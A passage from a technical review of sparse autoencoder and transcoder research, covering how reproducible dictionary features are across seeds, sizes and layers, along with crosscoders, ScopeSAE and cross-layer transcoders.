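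The meta-atoms also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-atom with its nearest counterpart from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many atoms in the larger dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of atoms from a smaller one, which makes them poor candidates for basic units. The larger dictionary may still add information, because the remaining 45% of the variance could be detail specific to each atom.

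### The case for a single list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definite list of features could exist even though SAEs vary this much. Like most work on SAEs, they assume that a representation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, at most $K$ out of $M$. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sparse codes never give the same vector.

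The first theorem is about uniqueness. Suppose every combination of $K$ features occurs somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. Then no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the representations exactly with shorter codes, or with the same number of atoms and the same code length. A dictionary with fewer atoms can reproduce them exactly only if its codes are at least twice as long.

The earlier nine-atom dictionary of coloured shapes doesn't contradict this, even though it describes a blue square with one atom instead of two, because colours and shapes in that example are either present or absent. If blue could have a strength of 2 while square had a strength of 1, the blue-square atom would point in the wrong direction and miss a tenth of the activation's squared length, so varying strengths give the separate features an advantage.

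The theorem's weak point is its condition that every combination of features occurs, because real features often exclude one another. For example, a token can't be both "cat" and "dog". The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which no practical SAE achieves.

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Rank the features by how often they are active, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$. A dictionary with $m$ atoms recovers feature $i$ if

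$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the dictionary's size. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and more features pass the test, starting with the most common. The theorem assumes the right code length, a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, and a certain amount of independence between features. A further theorem extends this to hierarchies of general and specific features.

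Intuitively, a dictionary entry that mixes two features is inefficient when only one of them is present. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". They would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own, so "tree" and "sidewalk" are better entries once both appear separately often enough.

### What the tests found

If the theory is right, much of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts. They counted an atom as recurring if every larger SAE contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. For the Gemini model, they also retrained three of the SAEs from a new random seed.

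| Atoms | Recur in every larger SAE, Gemini | Recur in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Match a second seed at the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Agreement between seeds falls with dictionary size here too, and at 32,768 atoms it isn't far above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which came from a stricter matching rule. The two papers differ more in how they interpret the numbers than in the numbers themselves. If the atomic theory is right, the atoms that fail to recur should mostly be rare, and in the larger SAEs an atom's frequency was a good predictor of whether it recurred. The pattern was less clear in Paulo and Belrose's data, where the most frequent atoms recurred in every run and the least frequent in none, but a significant number of unshared atoms were active more often than shared ones.

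A second test changed the training text. SAEs with 16,384 atoms, trained on five different mixtures of datasets, shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, the researchers computed principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. These are always the same for the same data, so they would pass any test that changes only the random seed. Across different data, at most 15% of them matched, and usually almost none. Some of the mixtures overlap, which probably raised the highest SAE figures, but the same overlap applied to the principal components.

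In the third test, the researchers looked for broad features that split and later return. They found the atom in the Gemini SAEs that best detected words starting with "a" and checked how often it was active on words starting with "ab". With 512 atoms in the dictionary, it was active on 96% of them. With 2,048, the figure fell to 24%, because a separate atom detected "ab" words instead. With 131,072, it was back to 95%, even though "ab" words still had their own atom. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use longer codes, so some feature splitting may result from codes that are too short.

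These results seriously challenge the claim that larger dictionaries only split features more and more finely, but they don't settle the question for a language model's layers. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, whereas the residual stream has a vector for every token at every layer. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. Even if the theory holds there, it would give each layer its own list of features, without linking the lists.

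### How much of the list does the theory guarantee?

The guarantee covers surprisingly few features. Suppose frequency falls as 1 over the square of rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as frequent as the first. The combined frequency of everything below rank $m$ is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \quad\text{or}\quad i \le \sqrt{m/C}.$$

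With $C = 1$, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms is guaranteed to recover the 64 most common features, and one of 131,072 atoms the 362 most common. Making the dictionary 32 times as large increases the guaranteed number less than sixfold, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. The theorem doesn't give $C$ a value, and a larger $C$ would guarantee fewer features at both sizes.

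The theorem's guarantee is much weaker if frequency declines more slowly with rank. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1 over rank. If the frequencies of a million features did the same, the combined frequency of the features beyond rank 131,072 would be about twice that of the most common feature, and with $C = 1$ the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover a much larger share of the features in simulations, so the bound is probably far from tight. Their main experiment also suggests this. In the Gemini SAEs, 303 atoms recurred at a dictionary size of 512, 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. Square-root growth would have multiplied the count by only 2.8 with each eightfold increase in size, but it rose about tenfold and then fivefold. However, an atom that recurs may not be a recovered feature, because two dictionaries can share the same mixture of features.

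The order in which dictionaries recover features matters more for completeness than the exact rate of recovery. If dictionaries recover common features first, one larger dictionary should find more of the rarer features than several small ones pooled together, because the small ones would mostly repeat the same common features.

### Unstable atoms in a shared space

When a direction from one training run doesn't reappear in a second, the second dictionary may lack it or may represent the same region with different atoms. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases by training 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 atoms with 64 active at a time, and the SAEs differed only in their starting weights.

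For each atom, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. More training didn't eliminate the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% of atoms after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable atoms mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms to compensate for this difference, reconstruction and the model's predictions worsened far less than when they removed stable ones. Unstable atoms also tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

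Different dictionaries can describe the same region. In the earlier example, three atoms set 120 degrees apart in a plane can rebuild any vector in that plane, using two atoms at a time. If all three turn by 60 degrees, they can still do so, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest original atom. A matching test would find no atoms in common between the two dictionaries, although both cover the same plane.

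Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable atoms were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run also described those of other runs well. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, the researchers placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

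This is good evidence that the space is reproducible, but the agreement is fairly loose. By the researchers' measure, the unstable atoms occupied about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so two runs could share that space and still differ in many other ways. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that this mechanism accounts for every unstable atom.

Stability, unlike interpretability scores, distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms collapsed, although many atoms still had convincing descriptions. The stable atoms therefore depend on something the model learned.

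### Can better training make the list reproducible?

The simplest remedy is more data, but good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has had enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared atom. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of atoms matched after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final level. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the atoms have the same index in both SAEs. This suggests that the runs shared their starting weights, in which case even these figures overstate how well independent runs would match.

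Even when two runs learn the same dictionary, their encoders can choose different atoms for the same activation. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can differ in this way and still reconstruct equally well. They also proved that two runs must give nearly the same atoms and codes if reconstruction error is low, atoms that are active together are nearly perpendicular, and the data contain enough different combinations of active atoms. They then trained SAEs designed to meet these conditions on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time.

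| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Also allows negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also penalizes overlapping atoms | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also uses a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The last column is a Jaccard similarity. If each run chooses 40 atoms for an activation, a score of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. On synthetic data, the full set of changes made the runs almost identical. On the language model, the same changes gave the best reconstruction but the least consistent codes, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

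*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) had more success by dropping the encoder. Its method searches for the best code for each activation separately, then updates the atoms to suit those codes, and penalizes similar atoms that are active together. Across two language models and two image models, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. Six types of SAE averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. Compared with the best of these types, the method improved atom similarity by only 2% and coefficient correlation by 13%.

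In synthetic experiments, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more consistent atoms also recovered more of the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90. Consistency is therefore a useful sign that a method has found the true atoms, at least among methods of this kind and for data that really are sparse sums. But a method could also be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time. An ITDA dictionary has no random starting weights, so the same text in the same order always produces the same atoms, whether or not the model uses them.

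Their dictionaries still changed with size. In an image model, one atom for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 atoms corresponded to six atoms in a dictionary of 12,288, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. The six had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another, so they probably share a common component. On the atomic theory, that would make them mixtures that a larger dictionary should separate. A method can therefore produce much the same dictionary on every run at a given size, even though the dictionary changes with size.

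### Does pooling runs or layers help?

Pooling runs without any selection mostly adds variants. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, each of the nine SAEs had about 11,500 atoms that appeared in no other run. A pool of all nine would contain some 103,000 of these atoms, more than three times as many as a single dictionary has in total. Some would be real features missing from the other runs, but if they behave like the unstable atoms in GPT-2, many would be alternative descriptions of the same regions.

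Gerasimov and colleagues got better results by using the pool to select atoms. They pooled the atoms from several runs, skipping any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimated how often each pooled atom reappeared across runs. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible atoms and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable atoms. It was also slightly easier to interpret, but slightly worse at removing one concept without affecting others. An SAE built from the least reproducible atoms did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

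This makes the list more reproducible, but not more complete. The new SAE is no larger than the originals and reconstructs no better. During the brief training, some of its atoms drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Similarly, pooling eight runs in the averaged ensembles described earlier usually improved reconstruction less than training one larger SAE.

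The filter doesn't carry over directly to layers. There is good reason to doubt an atom that appears in only one of several runs on the same layer, but an atom that appears at only one of several layers may be a feature the model computes only there. In GPT-2, the atoms with a match in the next layer were mainly the stable ones, so the unmatched atoms are probably a mixture of layer-specific features and accidents of one training run. A pool with one run per layer can't separate the two.

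Random seeds also affect how much neighbouring layers seem to share. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed. They think Balagansky and colleagues' success in matching atoms across Gemma 2's layers probably depends on the shared seed. With a different seed for each layer, fewer atoms would match and the merged pool would be larger, even for the same model.

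A better procedure would be to train several SAEs per layer from different seeds, keep the atoms that recur, and only then compare or merge the layers. The match rate between two runs on the same layer would also provide a baseline for the match rate between layers. Four runs for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers would mean training 48 SAEs. Leask and colleagues reported two to eight hours per SAE, so this would take 4 to 16 days on one machine.

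## What do separate dictionaries miss about how layers work together?

Separate dictionaries list the directions, or atoms, that each layer uses, but not which atoms depend on which. Running all the dictionaries on the same text recovers many of these links. Researchers have also trained joint dictionaries on several layers, and these can describe a model with fewer atoms than a pool of separate ones. But joint dictionaries aren't better on every measure, and some can misrepresent the steps a model takes to compute its output.

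### The same atoms in two different models

Suppose a tiny model has one feature in the MLP output of layer 1 and another in the MLP output of layer 2, each active on half of all inputs. In one version of the model, the second feature copies the first, and in another, the two are independent.

| Version | Both active | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
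| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A perfect dictionary for each layer has a single atom, which points in the same direction in both models. The pooled list of atoms therefore includes every feature but is the same for both models, even though they work differently.

Although the list of atoms doesn't distinguish the two versions, we can tell them apart by running both dictionaries on the same text and comparing the codes. In the copying version, the two atoms always agree. In the independent version, they agree on only half of the inputs, and the chance of 20 agreements in a row is about one in a million.

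Finding the links this way is harder in a real model. If two neighbouring layers have 24,576 atoms each, there are about 600 million pairs to compare. Comparing pairs can also miss a link. Suppose two independent layer 1 features are each active half the time, and a layer 2 feature is active when exactly one of them is. The layer 2 feature is then uncorrelated with either one, although the two together determine it.

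The codes also don't show whether one feature causes another. In a third version of the model, both features could copy something in the token's embedding, and the codes would look the same as in the first version. To tell the two versions apart, a researcher has to switch off the layer 1 feature and see whether the layer 2 feature disappears too.

### One dictionary for every layer

Using the same atoms at every layer is one way to make links between layers visible. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted a single dictionary to all 12 layers of BERT, an early Google language model. For each atom, it plotted the average of the 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. The curves were fairly smooth, so atoms tended to strengthen and fade gradually from layer to layer.

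One atom responded to the word "left". Its strongest examples mixed several senses of the word at layer 0, but by layer 4 they all used it as a verb, as in "his employees left". Its coefficient at layer 4 alone identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. Separate dictionaries might well contain several atoms for "left", with nothing in the pooled list to connect them.

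In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on residual stream activations from all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. Because the residual stream carries information forward, they expected an atom that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones. Instead, an atom was usually active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer varied between tokens.

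They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by the atom's coefficient there. Let $V$ be the variance for all the atoms together, $V_{\text{atom}}$ the average variance for one atom across all its tokens, and $V_{\text{token}}$ the average variance for one atom on one token. The measures are two ratios:

$$\frac{V_{\text{atom}}}{V} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{V_{\text{token}}}{V_{\text{atom}}}$$

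The first ratio measures how widely an atom's activity is spread across layers when all tokens are considered together. It ranged from 54% to 88% and generally increased with model size. The second ratio measures how much of that spread occurs within a single token, and it was only about 1–10%.

A high first ratio therefore doesn't mean that atoms persist. If the combined activity of all atoms is spread evenly over 12 layers, its variance is 11.9. An atom that is active at layer 3 for half of its tokens and at layer 9 for the other half has a variance of 9, or 76% of the total, although it is never active at two layers for the same token.

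It is also unclear whether atoms span more layers in larger models. An alternative measure based on entropy increased slightly with size in the Pythia models. Another, the share of layers at which an atom is active on at least 0.1% of tokens, did not increase, but it depends heavily on the threshold. Activations at neighbouring layers become more similar in larger models, which makes some increase in span plausible.

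A likely reason for the lack of persistence is that features change direction from layer to layer, so an atom with a fixed direction stops matching them. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates. Atoms then spread over somewhat more layers within a single token, but the first ratio fell to around 40%. The researchers conclude that this drift is a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs.

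### One atom, with a direction for each layer

A crosscoder allows for drift by giving each atom a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one code from all the layers together and use it to rebuild each of them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\, x_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{l}_{\text{dec}}$$

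In a crosscoder, two features that are always active together can share one atom. In the example with two features, the crosscoder needs one atom for the copying version and two for the independent version, so its list of atoms distinguishes the two models.

This merging doesn't directly lower the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each coefficient by the sum of the lengths of the atom's directions. If all the coefficients and lengths are 1, the merged atom adds 2 to the penalty on half of the inputs, for an average of 1. Two separate atoms each add 1 on half of the inputs, so their combined average is also 1. Merging helps by freeing an atom to represent something else.

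In preliminary experiments, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the residual-stream layers of an 18-layer model. Most atoms peaked in strength at one layer and weakened on either side, but many were still fairly strong at most or all layers. The atoms' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially even where the atoms stayed strong.

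Crosscoders can also simplify an account of how features interact. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are present at all five layers and combine to form a third, which is present at the last three. Separate dictionaries need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 atoms to describe this, along with many links that only record that a feature persists from one layer to the next, while an ideal crosscoder needs three atoms.

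A crosscoder's disadvantage is that each atom has only one coefficient per token, shared by all layers. If a feature appears at layer 3 for one token and layer 9 for another, the crosscoder can't express the difference by changing that coefficient. Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design, which joined the activations from all layers into one vector, but dropped it because it obscured how information moves through the model. They found that a feature's active layer varies between tokens, which suggests that sharing one coefficient is a real limitation.

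### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Another approach keeps one dictionary per layer but stops each from describing what an earlier layer already predicts. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose several layers of a model and fit an affine map from each chosen layer to the next. They then train the later layer's SAE on what the map fails to predict:

$$r_{m+1} = x_{m+1} - (A_m x_m + c_m)$$

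To rebuild the later activation, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier one and add the SAE's output.

In the example with two features, the map predicts the second feature perfectly in the copying version, so the layer 2 SAE has nothing left to describe. In the independent version, that SAE must describe the whole feature. The link is now recorded in the map rather than in the atoms. For Pythia-1.4B, each map's matrix has about 4 million entries, which adds less than 2% to the size of an SAE, but a dense matrix is much harder to read than a short list of links.

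Poduval and colleagues compared these residualized SAEs with ordinary ones at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. Every SAE had 65,536 atoms, with 40 to 320 active at a time. The residualized SAEs explained less of the variance in the original activations, 78.0–86.4% compared with 82.3–90.2%. However, their atoms were less redundant, and the SAEs preserved the model's predictions better in most tests.

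The hardest test replaced all four layers in order, so each SAE received activations already altered by the earlier SAEs. Ordinary SAEs did better with very few active atoms, and residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320.

In an easier test, every SAE received clean activations, and the residualized SAEs always did better. With 320 active atoms per layer, they raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. But this test is weak evidence of how well the layers work together, because overwriting the residual stream at layer 18 removes the effects of the earlier replacements. The result depends only on the reconstruction at layer 18. For that reconstruction, the residualized SAEs use codes from all four layers, or up to 1,280 active atoms, while an ordinary SAE uses 320. Both methods use the same total across the four layers, so the extra atoms are a legitimate advantage of linking the layers, but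 the better result isn't evidence that the layer 18 dictionary is better.

On Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers in order raised the loss by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74–1.09 with residualized ones. The residualized SAEs did much better, but even a rise of 0.74 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half, and the tests replaced at most 7 of the model's 42 layers.

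Residualizing doesn't help with everything. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs usually did better than residualized ones at removing a misleading attribute while keeping the information needed for a task.

### Choosing one layer for each token

RouteSAE, introduced in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, uses a single SAE for several layers but applies it to only one layer per token. A small router adds up the activations from the candidate layers, uses the sum to score each layer, and selects the layer with the highest score. The router and the SAE train together to reduce reconstruction error.

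On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active atoms, RouteSAE produced 22.5% more interpretable atoms than the baseline SAEs and had a 22.3% higher interpretability score. But random routing sometimes produced even more interpretable atoms, although its count fell faster as the codes got longer. It is therefore unclear whether the learned choice of layer caused the increase in interpretable atoms.

A later comparison was less favourable to RouteSAE. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained RouteSAE on the same model and found that its router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. RouteSAE also had slightly fewer interpretable atoms than an ordinary TopK SAE, 2,784 against 2,916. They argue that training for reconstruction leads the router to choose whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct.

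Their own method, ScopeSAE, chooses the layer that matters most for predicting the next token. Each layer's score is

$$s_l = x_l \cdot \nabla_{x_l} \log p(\text{next token}),$$

which estimates how much the log probability of the next token would fall if the activation at layer $l$ were zero. The method rescales the scores, picks the highest of nine candidate layers, and trains one SAE on the chosen activations. At test time it puts the reconstruction back at the chosen layer.

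With 64 active atoms, ScopeSAE lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.20, so the model predicted text better than with its own activations. A TopK SAE at layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10. ScopeSAE also lowered the loss on three other models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Lawson and colleagues had already reported this effect, a change of −0.08 for one of their multi-layer SAEs with a tuned lens, though Zeng and colleagues believed it was new.

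### Does the next token give away the answer?

ScopeSAE uses the true next token to choose a layer, so the choice could leak information about that token. Choosing among nine options can convey up to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ units of log probability per token, about 11 times the observed gain.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with the model's own top prediction in place of the true next token. The loss fell by 0.206, compared with 0.197 when they used the true token, so the gain doesn't depend on knowing it.

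ScopeSAE's gain depends on training one SAE on the selected activations, and the choice of layer isn't enough on its own either. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE for each candidate layer and applied the same selection rule. Together, these SAEs have nine times as many atoms as ScopeSAE, but the loss was 0.081 higher.

Most of the gain seems to come from making the model more confident in what it already predicts:

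| Layer chosen using | Change in loss when the top prediction is right | Change when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True next token | −0.438 | +0.144 |
| Model's own prediction | −0.469 | +0.167 |

These figures match the overall changes if the top prediction is right about 59% of the time. Extra confidence can't improve the average loss of a perfectly calibrated model, so the gain may depend on how badly calibrated the original predictions were on this text.

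ScopeSAE lowered the model's loss but reproduced the model less faithfully than the TopK SAE did. A description of a model should reproduce its mistakes and uncertainty, so a loss below the original model's is a form of error. ScopeSAE's reconstruction error was 0.24, against 0.13 for the TopK SAE, and it changed the model's output distribution much more. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to bring the outputs closer to the original model's, the change in loss went from −0.20 to +0.07.

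ScopeSAE also describes only one of the nine candidate activations for each token. Although it uses a single dictionary, 87 of the 100 atoms that Zeng and colleagues examined drew their activations entirely from one layer. ScopeSAE had 5,319 interpretable atoms, compared with 2,916 for the TopK SAE, so it may still be useful for finding features that affect predictions.

### Modelling how features are computed

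All the dictionaries discussed so far in this section describe activations, but a transcoder describes part of the computation, because it predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each atom reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the code computed at layer $k$, and $\hat{y}_l$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $l$.

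In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of up to 10 million atoms and left attention unchanged. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The figure for ordinary text could be higher or lower, because the test left out easy tokens, which the transcoder would probably match more often, and tokens that the original model gets wrong, where it might do worse.

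With attention patterns held fixed, each atom's effect on later atoms is linear, apart from the threshold at which those atoms become active. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore calculate how much one atom contributes to another on a particular prompt and draw a graph of the links. They add back the reconstruction errors for that prompt so that the output matches the model's exactly. They acknowledge that the model may still use a different mechanism, so they also change atoms and check whether the model responds as the graph predicts. It generally did, with some deviations. The graphs don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another.

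Separate transcoders can provide such graphs too. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how the public Circuit Tracer library first supported transcoders trained for individual layers and later added cross-layer ones. Separate training therefore doesn't rule out explaining how layers are linked, as long as each dictionary predicts what its layer does.

Errors can accumulate when transcoders replace many layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares three tests: replacing one MLP at a time, replacing all of them while giving each transcoder clean inputs, and replacing all of them while letting errors pass from layer to layer. A perfectly faithful replacement would score about the same on all three. The paper also reports that a method for decomposing the model's weights achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than either kind of transcoder. Part of that advantage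 may come from training the method on the model's final output, since the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs.

### When a shared atom hides a step

Letting atoms write to later layers can hide intermediate steps. A LessWrong post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, shows this with a small network built by hand. The network takes four inputs and computes whether both $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

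The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but never used an atom at the second layer. Its first-layer atoms formed a lookup table, with one atom for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true. Each of these atoms wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Cutting the connection between the layers of the real network breaks its computation, so the transcoder did not compute the answers the way the network does.

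The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. When the answer is true, the network has three active neurons, two for the pairs and one for the result, while the transcoder needs only one active atom. Once an atom is active, writing to another layer as well adds little to the penalty.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active atoms at the first layer as at later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the output came from atoms in its first two layers, while with separate transcoders every layer contributed roughly equally. Different groups trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, so differences in training may explain part of this result.

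The same thing could happen in the original example with two features. A cross-layer transcoder could use one atom that writes to both layers to describe the version in which the layer 2 feature copies the layer 1 feature. It could use the same atom to describe the version in which both features copy the embedding, even though layer 2 depends on layer 1 only in the first version.

### Joint dictionaries against pools of separate ones

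To test whether joint training itself helps, researchers have to compare a joint dictionary with a set of separate dictionaries, one for each layer it covers. RouteSAE's baselines don't include such a set. Three of the studies above include one, as does *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), which uses an image model.

| Study | Joint dictionary | What was equal | Result |
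|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Crosscoder | Total number of atoms | The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Crosscoder | Loss reached | The crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute |
| Lawson and colleagues | Multi-layer SAE | Training cost, roughly | Similar accuracy, with far fewer atoms in the joint dictionary |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder | Total number of atoms | The joint transcoder matched the model's top token more often |
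| *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* | Cross-layer transcoder | Type of sparsity | Very similar behaviour |

Dictionaries with the same number of atoms can have different numbers of parameters. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, each crosscoder atom has 18 decoder directions, one per layer, while an atom in a separate SAE has one, so a crosscoder with the same number of atoms stores about 18 times as many weights. Similarly, an atom in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder writes to nine layers on average.

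The crosscoder's clearest advantage is its shorter codes. If a feature persists through all 18 layers, separate dictionaries need an active atom at each layer, while a crosscoder needs only one. For the same reconstruction error, the crosscoder used far fewer active atoms in total. Lindsey and colleagues note that clustering separately trained atoms could in theory achieve the same reduction, but they expect differences between training runs to make this difficult.

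Lawson and colleagues trained a joint dictionary for Pythia-410m with 65,536 atoms, while the separate dictionaries for the model's 24 layers had about 1.6 million in total. Each separate SAE did best on its own layer, but the joint one performed comparably at every layer they compared, which excluded the last. This suggests that much of the pool is redundant. The result may also reflect how little reconstruction depends on dictionary size, since in the GPT-2 SAEs discussed earlier, an eightfold increase in atoms reduced the error by only 22%.
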